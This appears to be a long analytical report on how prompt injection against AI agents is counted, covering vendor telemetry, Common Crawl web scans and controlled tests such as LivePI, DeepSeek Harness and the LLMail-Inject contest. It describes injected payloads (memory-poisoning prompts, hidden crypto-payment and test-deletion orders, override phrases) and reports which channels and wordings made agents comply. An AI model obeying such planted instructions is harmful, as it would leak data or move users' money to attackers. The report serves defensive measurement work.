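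Lakera also found that indirect attacks succeeded after fewer attempts than direct ones. This is potentially valuable because few detection figures compare the two routes. However, counting attempts per success requires knowing when an attack has worked. A game can record that easily, but in a customer's application a successful attack might go unnoticed until data turns up somewhere else, or might never be noticed.

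Check Point's report presents the finding about system prompts as its own research and links to Lakera's article. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agent Attacks in Q4 2025 Signal New Risks for 2026* quotes Mateo Rojas-Carulla, Check Point's head of research for AI agent security, on what "Lakera's Q4 2025 data" shows. Check Point and Lakera therefore do not independently confirm each other's finding.

### Telemetry that names the channel

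Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts meant to influence an assistant's memory. The count covers only pre-filled links to AI assistants, which websites often place behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. A typical prompt was a request to summarize a web page and remember the site as a trusted source.

The prompts came from 31 companies, all real businesses trying to promote themselves, including one that sells security products. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including a software package that adds the buttons to a website. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to get a site cited in AI answers.

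Because Microsoft counted distinct prompts, a prompt that appeared in one email counts the same as one that appeared in a million. Microsoft doesn't say how many links it reviewed, so readers can't calculate a rate. It also doesn't report how many people clicked, although it published a search that its customers can use to find employees who did. A click wouldn't prove that the assistant had saved the instruction. Microsoft found that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier.

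The choice of search terms can also shape such a finding. Microsoft reports that every prompt it found contained an instruction meant to have a lasting effect, such as "remember". The searches it published look for links containing "remember", "trusted", "cite" and similar words. If its researchers searched in the same way, they would have found few prompts of any other kind. They would also have missed most prompts in other languages, and website buttons if nobody had emailed the buttons' links.

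The count changed as other organisations repeated it. Check Point described the 50 prompts as 50 "cases". The automatically written summary of OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) gave the number of companies as "over 50" instead of 31. The OECD's monitor also classified the whole finding as one incident, partly because Microsoft had tracked actual attempts.

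Microsoft's email filter may eventually provide a broader count. On 9 July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that Defender for Office 365, its email security product, would detect injected prompts in messages sent to customers on its more expensive plans. The product treats these messages as high-confidence phishing and quarantines them, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026). A company that records only its total number of phishing emails will therefore include prompt injections without knowing how many. The filter acts before an assistant can read the message, so each correct detection is a failed attempt. Any rise in detections after July would partly reflect the filter's introduction.

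For Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft distinguishes direct attacks, which it calls "user prompt injection", from indirect attacks, which it calls "cross-prompt injection", so it should be able to publish a separate total for each.

A case from September 2026 shows how raw detection counts can make ordinary phishing look like a wave of prompt injection. Microsoft had a signature, or detection rule, for text written in invisible characters, a method that prompt injection researchers had made popular. Matches rose sharply from 9 February and stayed high on weekdays for about three months. Microsoft's researchers traced them to a large phishing campaign (Microsoft, 2026). The attackers had used the invisible characters to split words such as "funding" so that email filters wouldn't recognise them, and the hidden characters contained no instructions for an AI.

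Other email telemetry suggests a different main target from Lakera's data. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, report that almost all the prompt injections the email security company Sublime sees among its customers try to persuade an AI security tool that a malicious message is harmless. PointGuard AI lists a similar campaign called Hades, in which attackers put prompts in software packages to mislead AI systems that check for malware.

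Lakera's finding that attackers mostly want the system prompt is compatible with Sublime's. Sublime looks at email, where an attacker first has to get past a filter, while Lakera looks at prompts sent to applications and a game, where the attacker can often see the reply. Each company found the most common aim in the traffic it monitors, so neither result can be applied to prompt injection as a whole.

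### The commercial interest of those who count

Most of these companies sell protection against the attacks they count. CrowdStrike's article on indirect injection ends by promoting a product that the company says was up to 99% effective at stopping prompt injections in its own tests. Check Point's blog post on its report gives the fivefold rise and then lists products, including a firewall that blocks prompt injections. In its launch announcement, Adversa AI warns readers not to "wait to be next".

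This gives the companies a reason to choose broad definitions and alarming comparisons, even if every number is correct. Their figures can then enter public databases. The OECD monitor's entry *AI Adoption Drives Surge in Cloud Security Attacks, Report Finds* (2025) covers a report in which the security company Palo Alto Networks stated that 99% of organisations had experienced attacks on their AI systems in the past year. The monitor's explanation treats the percentage as evidence of realised harm. The summary doesn't show what counted as an attack or how many used prompt injection.

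Companies that make AI assistants, such as Google and Microsoft, may be reluctant to publish successful attacks because they would not want customers to think that their assistants are easy to hijack. Microsoft also sells email security, so it has reasons both to publicise the threat and to reassure people about Copilot.

But ignoring the companies' data would leave a large gap, because outsiders can search public web pages but can't read private email or the prompts that employees send to an internal assistant. In Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants*, Microsoft warns that attempts to obtain sensitive information can go unnoticed without proper logs and telemetry.

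The companies also publish results that don't help their sales. Check Point reported that the rate for short payloads stayed flat, and Microsoft checked what the emails contained instead of reporting only its three months of matches. Such details make their other findings more credible.

The weight a figure deserves depends mainly on whether anyone else can check it. An example of a real attack is good evidence that the attack exists, whoever publishes it. A trend is harder to check because it requires the same detector, a similar group of customers and a known total throughout the period. Microsoft's count of memory prompts can't show a trend, but the company published the period it covered, the source of the links and searches for finding more. Any organisation that uses Defender for Office 365 can run those searches on its own email.

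## Scans of the public web

Anyone can count prompt injections on public web pages, because reading the pages requires no permission. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, publishes monthly archives of two to three billion pages, so people can search for text addressed to AI systems without visiting each site. Such a search counts text that is on a page, whether or not a model ever read it.

### A search of 1.2 billion pages

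*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed of these searches. The team processed about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, yielding 1.2 billion page addresses on 24.8 million hosts. A host is a named server, such as shop.example.com, and may have one page or millions.

Common Crawl finds pages through earlier crawls, site maps and news feeds, so it can miss servers that nothing links to. The team therefore added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines that find servers by scanning internet addresses. It took only responses that already matched one of its search phrases.

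The phrases came from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations. A typical one tells a model to disregard its earlier instructions. The researchers swapped in other verbs, targets and identities until they had 3,963 distinct phrases, then used an algorithm that looks for all of them in a single pass. They considered machine-learning detectors but found that these needed too much computation for a billion pages.

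The search produced 31,206 matches. Since a match may be a tutorial that quotes an attack, the researchers saved the surrounding text and grouped matches with the same phrase, context and position. They then checked them in six steps:

1. They accepted every match in an HTTP header without further review. Headers are lines of technical information that a server sends along with a page, and the researchers saw no ordinary reason for such phrases to appear there.
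2. They inspected a random sample of 1,000 groups by hand to learn which false alarms kept recurring, such as tutorials and code examples.
3. They gave the same label to matches with the same surrounding tags, address parameters and page topic.
4. They sorted the unresolved matches by domain and topic, and opened representative pages in a browser.
5. They gave priority to text that was hidden from view or explicitly addressed to language models.
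6. They reviewed the rest one by one, asking whether the text instructs an automated reader or merely quotes or describes an instruction.

Two reviewers split the matches and cross-checked a sample of 200 from each half. They settled disagreements by discussion, but the paper doesn't report how often they disagreed.

The team confirmed 15,387 injections. Just over half, 7,887, were in headers and so passed automatically under the first rule. Of the other 23,319 matches, only 7,500 were genuine, so a plain phrase search of the pages themselves would have been wrong about two times in three.

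*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) shows that header searches can also produce false positives. For the security company Signals Corps, Andrews examined the headers of 217 million page responses from Common Crawl's September 2026 archive. A detector that relied on AI-related header names would have flagged 910 sites by mistake. Khodayari and colleagues searched for whole phrases, so their rule is less likely to have this problem.

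### About eight pages per million

Only the Common Crawl part of the data can give a rate, because only there do we know how many pages the team searched. It contains 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts:

$$\frac{9{,}676}{1.2\ \text{billion pages}} \approx 8\ \text{per million} \qquad \frac{285}{24.8\ \text{million hosts}} \approx 11\ \text{per million}$$

Censys and Shodan added 3,312 injections but provided no total from which to calculate a rate. Dividing all 2,042 affected hosts by the 24.8 million hosts in Common Crawl would give 82 per million, which is about seven times too high because the 2,042 include hosts found through Censys and Shodan.

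Injection attempts are similarly rare in llms.txt files, which some sites publish to describe themselves to AI systems. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* covers 584,107 of these files. Ten matched the strictest test for injected instructions, according to Search Engine Journal's *Some Sites Use llms.txt Like robots.txt, Common Crawl Finds*. Four of the ten were genuine, or about 7 per million files, and in each case somebody had added the instruction to make a point. Andrews's company checked 113,457 sites and found injection attempts on two, or about 18 per million, though with so few cases the difference between the two rates means little.

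An agent's chance of encountering an injection also depends on which pages it visits. Khodayari and colleagues found that injections were less common among the 10,000 most popular domains and concentrated among those ranked between 100,000 and one million. An agent that mostly reads well-known sites should therefore encounter fewer than eight injected pages per million. But job listings, web hosting and shopping had higher rates even among some popular sites, so an agent that searches for jobs may encounter more.

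### Injections, pages, hosts and templates

Many of the injections are copies of each other with a word or two changed. Khodayari and colleagues grouped them into 363 templates, of which 54 account for 95% of all injections and 144 appear only once. The shares of four common templates vary considerably depending on whether injections, pages or hosts are counted. Each percentage is a share of the total for that unit in the combined data.

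| What the template asks for | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 3,504 (23%) | 2,722 (23%) | 373 (18%) |
| A story about a given subject | 1,463 (10%) | 1,463 (12%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Sending the user to a particular site | 1,262 (8%) | 359 (3%) | 1 (under 0.1%) |
| Repeating a fixed text indefinitely | 1,023 (7%) | 1,019 (9%) | 1,018 (50%) |

Requests for endless repetition make up half of all web injection if counted by host, 7% if counted by individual injection, and one of 363 entries if counted by template.

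Even the host count may overstate how many people made this choice. A header called X-LLM accounts for 1,022 injections on 1,017 hosts, so this template very probably appears there. A single hosting company or server program could have added the header to all of those hosts.

Khodayari and colleagues recommend counting either hosts or pages, depending on who placed the text. A site's operator can add the same header to every page with one setting, so the number of hosts is a better measure of operators' decisions. The number of pages is more informative on a job site, where thousands of employers may each write their own advertisement under one host name.

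### Who placed the text, and where

The researchers also classified each injection in the Common Crawl data by its source.

| Who placed the text | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 (77%) | 179 (63%) |
| Contributors, for example through job advertisements | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 (21%) | 25 (9%) |
| Users, for example in comments | 220 (1.8%) | 127 (1%) | 81 (28%) |

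Comments matter for security because they let a stranger put instructions on a site that readers trust. They account for under 2% of the injections but more than a quarter of the affected hosts.

In the combined data, headers contain the most injections, at 7,887. Ordinary page elements such as paragraphs contain 4,608, and structured data, which sites provide mainly for search engines, contains 1,996. Another 675 are in comments in page code, and 221 are in metadata such as page titles and the descriptions that messaging apps show with a link.

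Many agents will never receive the header text. Andrews points out that whether an agent receives it depends on which parts of a server's response its browsing tool passes to the model. A count of placed injections can therefore include thousands that a given agent could not read.

A person looking at the page won't see headers, code comments, structured data or most metadata. To check whether injections in ordinary page elements were visible, the team reloaded the pages in January 2026. Of the 2,939 injections still there, 2,703 were hidden and 236 were visible. The test for hidden text was fairly broad because it included any text with a contrast ratio below 4.5, the usual accessibility minimum, and many people can read text slightly below that ratio.

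Injections can stay online for a long time. The researchers looked up older copies of the 9,676 Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the copies they found from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. Two scans a few months apart will therefore count much of the same text, so adding their results would inflate the number of attempts.

But the archive check leaves out injections that disappeared before October 2025, so it makes injections look more durable than they are. The January visit instead checked what had happened to known injections. About a third of those in ordinary page elements had gone, for example because a job advertisement had expired or a form had changed. Some sites may also have shown a different page to the researchers' automated browser, so the team tried to rule this out by reloading pages in a normal browser.

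### What the text asks for

Two researchers labelled the aims of the injections, and gave some of them more than one label.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade an AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
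| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Most disruptive injections are requests for useless output, such as random numbers or the same word repeated millions of times. Only 157 contain commands, for example to delete files or database tables. Text meant to identify bots is usually a request for an AI to include a particular phrase in its answer. Employers can put such a request in a job advertisement to find out which applications a program wrote. Another 598 injections are honeypots, which reveal an agent by getting it to contact a certain address.

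Data theft accounts for fewer than one injection in a thousand. Nine of the 13 cases target the system prompt, and four target secrets such as access keys. At least one case, an instruction for the model to email its prompt data with a limerick about cheese, looks like a joke.

The division into offensive and defensive aims is less clear than the table suggests. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but in one of their examples a site owner is objecting to scraping, the automated copying of web content. The owner asks for random numbers and then declares that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. Since operators placed most of the Common Crawl injections, much of the "offensive" disruption may have the same motive.

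The paper also reports that 99% of the injections try to replace the model's current task. This figure is partly a result of the search method, because many of the search phrases were orders to drop earlier instructions. A page that simply asked an AI to prefer one brand would probably not have matched.

### Tests on 13 models

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow the injections the researchers had found. They drew 100 distinct injections at random, each with a page where it appeared, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four forms, giving 5,200 trials, and the researchers read every answer.

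| Form of the page | Injection followed | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, without the page's code | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser displays it, in text form | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML, the page's code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Overall, the models followed the injection in 81 trials, or 1.6%. Small models followed it most often, at 8% on plain text. The researchers think that the page's code helps a model because it shows that the text is hidden, whereas in plain text a hidden instruction looks like any other sentence.

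Some of the low rates are less reassuring because full pages were too long for some models, which failed before they could produce a usable summary. Plain text can also understate the danger, because removing the page's code removes the headers too. If any of the 100 injections came from headers, the models never saw them in the plain-text trials.

The researchers sampled distinct wordings, so an injection that appeared on a thousand pages was no more likely to enter the test than one that appeared once. The 1.6% is therefore not the chance that a typical injected page will work. In six trials, the model pointed out the injection and still followed it, for instance by answering in German.

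These tests examined how models read pages, and the researchers do not present them as tests of whole agents. The models had one task and no tools, so they could not send an email, open a second page or spend money. A real agent might be safer because its developer has added checks, or less safe because it works for longer and has more opportunities to go wrong.

Two smaller experiments came closer to real use. Andrews put instructions in headers and had three Claude models read them in the coding agent Claude Code. By default, the models noticed the instructions but ignored them. But when the user had asked them to do what the site said, they complied in seven of nine runs.

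In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had tested a real malicious site. The site supposedly offered a Python software library and contained hidden instructions for agents to pay a small "license fee" in cryptocurrency. Zscaler gave an agent browsing and payment tools and ran it with 26 models. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, four made the payment: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker's wallet had received some money, but no payments in the amount the site requested, so there is no sign that an agent in real use paid.

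### Google's repeated scan

Google's threat researchers published their own scan in April 2026. They also used Common Crawl, and narrowed down the pages with three filters:

1. A search for common injection phrases picked out candidate pages.
2. Google's model Gemini judged the intent of the suspicious text and whether it belonged to the page's subject or looked out of place.
3. People reviewed the results.

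The second filter saves a great deal of human work, but Khodayari and colleagues caution that a language model looking for injections has to read them and may itself be susceptible. Google doesn't say how many pages passed each filter.

Google sorted most of what it found into these categories:

- harmless pranks, such as asking an assistant to change its tone;
- helpful guidance, such as asking it to add context to a summary;
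- search engine optimisation, which promotes a business over its competitors;
- deterrence, which tries to keep AI agents away;
- malicious text, which aims to steal data or destroy files.

The post gives no number for any category. Its only statistic is a 32% relative increase in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026, which Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) called a "sharp uptick".

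Google gives no base count for the 32% rise, just as Check Point gives none for its fivefold rise, so readers can't tell how much it means. Random variation could easily explain a rise from 25 cases to 33, but would be an unlikely explanation for a rise from 2,500 to 3,300. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the archives. If it compared raw counts, a larger February archive could have produced some of the increase.

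Google found little sophistication. The data-theft attempts were few, and the example it shows came from a website author running an experiment. Google did not see significant use of the advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025, and it judged the file-deletion commands unlikely to work. Khodayari and colleagues' 13 cases of attempted data theft are consistent with this, but the two results aren't fully independent because both teams searched Common Crawl for similar phrases. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated. The payment site that Zscaler reported had working payment code and used tricks to rank high in search results, so it was already more elaborate than the pranks and experiments that Google mostly found.

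### Unit 42 and Forcepoint

Two security companies have used their own telemetry to report on web injections. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, from March 2026, describes 13 cases in detail and lists 16 web addresses with injections. Its most elaborate case was a scam advertisement for "military" glasses, with 24 separate attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working against an advertisement checker in real use.

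Across all the injections in Unit 42's telemetry, the most common aim was producing irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). The most common way of delivering the instructions was visible text (37.8%).

Unit 42 doesn't report the number of cases behind these percentages. It must be well above 13, because one chart shows shares of 2.1% and 1.8%, and a gap that small requires more than 250 observations. Unit 42 also doesn't say whether it counted prompts, pages or sites, which could greatly affect the percentages. If it counted about 250 prompts, the 24 on the scam advertisement would make up 9.6%, enough to account for the entire content moderation share.

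Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published in the same week as Google's scan, presents ten cases from the security company Forcepoint. Forcepoint's telemetry had flagged pages that contained one of four phrases. Sewani gives no percentages, and with ten cases, each would count for ten percentage points. One of the cases, a site that tells agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, also appears in Unit 42's report, so the two reports together describe at most 22 different cases.

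| Study | Where the pages came from | Pages searched | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Common Crawl, Censys and Shodan | 1.2 billion, in Common Crawl | 15,387 injections |
| Google | Common Crawl | 2 to 3 billion per monthly archive | Not published |
| Unit 42 | Its own telemetry | Not published | 13 described, total not published |
| Forcepoint | Its own telemetry | Not published | 10 described, total not published |

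The companies' reports make the web look more dangerous than Khodayari and colleagues' data do. Destroying data accounts for 14.2% of the aims in Unit 42's telemetry, while commands of any kind appear in only 1% of the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' larger study. Visible text is also far more common in Unit 42's figures. Andrews notes that none of Unit 42's ten delivery methods involves headers, but this explains little of the gap, because without headers the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed as visible would still be only 3% of the total. The two teams may have defined "visible" differently, and a security company's telemetry probably contains more suspicious sites than a general archive does.

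Sewani thinks that templates shared across several domains suggest organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found far more repeated wording but say their data do not show coordination. Website owners can copy a well-known phrase from a blog or from each other, so repetition alone is weak evidence of organised crime.

Repetition within one site can also look like a widespread attack. Sewani describes an invisible instruction to send users to the site it appears on, ending with an order to stop there. He calls the technique one of the most widely deployed. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, the template that makes the same kind of request and ends the same way appears 1,262 times, all on one host.

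### Is an instruction to keep out an attack?

Many website owners don't want AI companies to copy their work. They usually state this in robots.txt, a file that lists which pages each crawler may read. Compliance is voluntary, and Khodayari and colleagues cite research showing that AI agents don't consistently comply. Some owners therefore put instructions for the model in the pages themselves.

The studies classify anti-scraping text differently. Khodayari and colleagues call it defensive. Google puts it in a separate category from malicious text, although Help Net Security's summary of Google's post lists it among the malicious examples. Unit 42 rates ordinary anti-scraping text as low severity, but gives a medium rating to text that makes an assistant refuse a page, for example by deliberately triggering its safety filters.

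Sewani treats even apparent notices from site owners as attacks. One of his ten cases is a hidden statement that AI systems are forbidden by the copyright owner to answer questions about the page and should write a poem about corn instead, which he classifies as denial of service. Another is an instruction to AI systems to credit a named person and keep mentioning cows. Sewani calls this "attribution hijacking", though the person named seems to be the site's author.

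A better test is what the text instructs the model to do. "The author does not allow AI training on this article" is information, which a model can pass on to its user. An order to abandon the task and refuse to answer is an attempt to override the user, so it is prompt injection even if the owner has a good reason. Such an order may stop a company collecting training data, but it may equally stop a blind reader who has asked an assistant to describe the page.

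Some owners go further than keeping AI agents out. Google found a site that lured agents to a page of endless text, apparently to waste their resources. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes software maintainers who planted hostile instructions for coding agents in their own projects. The maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool, hid an instruction in the tool's output telling agents to delete tests. It's unclear whether any agent obeyed, but if one did, a programmer who had only installed the tool could lose work.

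Instructions to AI can also be protective. Unit 42's article begins with an instruction for AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow the commands it quotes. The agent's user did not write this instruction but would probably welcome it.

Some site owners use llms.txt to refuse crawlers without first blocking them in robots.txt, the usual method. Common Crawl found 32 llms.txt files that appeared to refuse its crawler, and it could check the robots.txt files of 31 of those sites. According to Search Engine Journal, none of the 31 blocked the crawler outright, and 15 did not restrict it at all.

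Khodayari and colleagues labelled 4,093 of the 15,387 injections as data protection and 3,096 as bot identification, but some may have both labels. Excluding both groups as defensive text would therefore remove between 27% and 47% of the total.

### What the scans miss

Khodayari and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound for one kind of injection, explicit text on public pages. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login, which excludes most social media. Google says it will study social media separately. Common Crawl also obeys robots.txt. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* checked the 10,000 most popular websites and could read the robots.txt files of 6,368. Of these, 17.8% blocked Common Crawl's crawler.

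The scans can't reach private email and documents either, and injections may be much more common there. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, reports injected text in about 1% of 196,682 résumés. That is more than a thousand times the rate for web pages, which makes sense because job applicants have an obvious reason to influence screening software. In IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*, an engineer at Sublime says he saw a few dozen distinct phishing emails in one week with long hidden passages, such as a romance novel, meant to make an AI filter classify the message as harmless. No phrase search would recognise these passages, but they aren't prompt injection, and neither are the million emails with harmless filler in the OECD's monitor.

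The phrase searches would all miss instructions inside images, unfamiliar wording, other languages and encoded text. They would have missed the Morse code message that led Grok and Bankrbot to hand over cryptocurrency in May 2026, both because it was in code and because it was on a social network. They would probably also miss the prompts that Microsoft found behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, because a request to remember a site doesn't have to mention earlier instructions.

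Finally, the scans miss sites that show their instructions only to AI agents, as in JFrog's demonstration. Nobody knows how many sites do this, but Andrews found that many could take the first step, which is identifying AI bots. In her scan, 139 sites sent a header recording whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. She advises companies to check important sites by visiting them under an AI agent's name.

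## Controlled tests and attack contests

A web scan can find injected instructions but can't show whether an agent would obey them. Researchers measure that with controlled tests, in which they plant the instructions themselves and record what the agent does.

### How testers calculate a success rate

Testers try to hold constant the model and the software around it, the user's task, the channel and the attacker's goal. For example, they might ask an agent to summarise an inbox in which one email contains an instruction to forward private messages, then repeat the test with a different model. If nothing else changes, a large difference in the results comes from the model.

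The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack works:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{successful trials}}{\text{all trials}} \times 100\%$$

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) counts a trial as successful only if the planted content influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. The first condition excludes the agent's unrelated mistakes.

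The rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of working, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be $1-(1-p)^k$. In Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported, a single attack on an agent that operated a computer through its graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time. By the formula, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed, but the actual success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%, so some of the test scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

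### LivePI: seven channels with working accounts

In a study published in May 2026, Zhao and colleagues installed the agent OpenClaw on a rented server. They gave it a browser, test accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Gmail, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a limited balance. The attacker had five goals, including forwarding a summary of the inbox to a stranger, switching off the firewall and transferring cryptocurrency. Seven channels, 12 attack techniques and five goals give 420 possible combinations, but not every technique suits every channel, so the researchers built 169 test cases and ran them with five models.

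| Channel | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats (WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack) | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Code repositories and packages | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Local files | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Online tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
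| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The group chat result has more to do with how OpenClaw labels messages than with the models. The attacker was an unverified member of a shared group who mentioned the agent in a message. OpenClaw passed such messages to the model labelled as user messages, whereas it labelled emails and web pages as tool results. Zhao and colleagues count this as indirect injection, but one could just as well call it direct, since the attacker wrote to the agent and the model received the message as a user's.

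The repository result is much less certain. With only four cases, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 40%. Like ordinary malware, these attacks also put the harmful behaviour in the code, so an agent that installed the package could do damage without obeying any written instruction.

GPT-5.3 judged whether each attack had succeeded, and the researchers checked concrete effects such as sent emails and transactions. They acknowledge that the judge may be biased, especially because one of the tested models belongs to the same family. They also didn't repeat the runs to measure how much the results vary by chance.

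### DeepSeek Harness: 16 channels of equal size

In August 2026, Ying, Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab tested DeepSeek Harness, an open-source framework for building agents, with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their tests, reported in *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), replaced dangerous tools with dummies that recorded what the agent tried to do. The agent could not move real money, so a success in this study means an attempted action.

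Ying and colleagues tested every combination of 16 channels, 35 attacker goals and two ways of presenting the content, which gives 1,120 base cases. In text mode, the agent received a plain-text imitation of, for example, a spreadsheet. In file mode, the researchers built the content in its proper format and extracted the text from it. They ran each base case with a plainly worded instruction and 12 altered versions, for a total of 14,560 runs.

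The results for half of the channels show the range. Each percentage is based on 455 runs.

| Channel | Text mode | File mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Unicode characters | 0.0% | 25.5% |
| Skills | 14.3% | 16.0% |
| Chat messages | 9.5% | 1.3% |
| Calendar events | 7.7% | 4.2% |
| Documents | 5.5% | 7.3% |
| Web pages | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| Email headers | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Log files | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Hidden characters had the highest rate, but only in file mode. A tester who used plain text instead of files would have concluded that they were harmless. Skills, the instruction files that agents load, were the only channel with a rate above 10% in both modes.

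Every run was assessed both by fixed rules, which checked, for instance, whether the agent had called the right tool with the attacker's account number, and by a language model, which read the whole record. The share of full successes was similar, at 5.6% under the rules and 5.3% under the language model. But the language model classed another 7.3% of runs as partial successes, compared with 2.0% under the rules. The attack therefore had some effect in 7.6% of runs under the rules and 12.6% under the language model.

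The choice of goals had an even larger effect. Three of the 35 goals only required the agent to include a certain phrase in its answer, and these attacks succeeded in 35.7% of runs, as scored by the language model. Attacks with the other 32 goals, which required an action such as sending an email or making a payment, succeeded in 2.5%. The three easy goals accounted for more than half of the full successes, so leaving them out would have halved the headline rate.

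The wording of the injection also affected the success rate. In text mode, falsely telling the agent that its task was already complete raised the rate from 5.5% to 16.6%. "Context ignoring", the familiar order to disregard earlier instructions, lowered it to 0.2%. Most web scans search for this kind of phrase, so the injections that are easiest to find may be among the least effective.

### LLMail-Inject: thousands of tries at one inbox

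Researchers wrote the attacks for both of those tests in advance. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which participants attacked a simulated email assistant and could improve their attacks as they went. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants submitted 461,640 emails, of which 208,095 were distinct. The assistant ran on Microsoft's Phi-3-medium or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with various defences that the organisers had described to the participants.

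The channel was always email, and the goal was nearly always to make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. At the hardest level, the message had to contain a confidential profit forecast from another email. The organisers recorded how far each submission got, which makes the contest one of the few sources that separates several stages of an attack. These are the approximate figures for the first phase:

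| Stage reached | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Sent by a participant | 371,000 |
| Retrieved by the assistant | 362,000 |
| Not flagged by a detector | 180,000 |
| Assistant used its email tool | 7,200 |
| Email had the right recipient | 6,100 |
| Email also had the right content | 3,000 |

Fewer than 1% of submissions therefore succeeded. The assistant also produced the right email for another 21,400 submissions, but a detector had flagged them. The success rate would have been nearly 7% if judged by the model's behaviour alone.

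Even the lower rate makes the assistant look safer than it was, because participants could try again without penalty and submitted many failed drafts. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also calculated what share of the teams that attacked each version of the assistant eventually broke it. At the hardest level with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of teams got past a text classifier, 32% got past a language model acting as a detector, and 17% got past all the defences combined. Across the first phase, successful teams made an average of 89 failed submissions before getting past the classifier and 506 before getting past the language model.

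The organisers later replayed attacks from the contest on other models, counting any unauthorised use of the tool as a success. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 22.8% against GPT-5. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, they succeeded 32% of the time, compared with less than 5% for attacks in older tests with fixed templates.

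### Which channels were weakest

The results of the two studies that compare many channels are partly consistent. In both, attacks worked best through channels that the agent treats as a source of instructions, which were group chats in OpenClaw and skills in DeepSeek Harness. Attacks through email and web content usually worked less well.

The results differ most clearly for chat. Attacks through chat always succeeded in LivePI, but their success rate in DeepSeek Harness was at most 9.5%. The likely reason is that the agent in DeepSeek Harness fetched chat messages with a tool, so they arrived as outside data rather than as the user's own words. A success rate for chat in one product is therefore hard to apply to another, even if the attacker types the same message in both.

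Success rates for email attacks range from under 1% of contest submissions to 20% of LivePI cases with GPT-5.3-Codex. Only the contest figure reflects the effect of detectors and counts abandoned drafts, so the gap doesn't mean the contest's older models were safer.

AI companies also publish results by type of task. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, includes a test by the security company Gray Swan with 1,804 attacks selected from public contests. When an attacker had 15 attempts, the success rate was 4.1% for agents that operated a computer through its graphical interface, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use. Across all three, it was 1.0%. Most models from other companies had rates between 24% and 53%. These categories don't correspond exactly to channels, because they describe the agent's task, and a coding agent may read web pages, issue reports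 and packages. A safety filter passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which handled about half of the coding runs.

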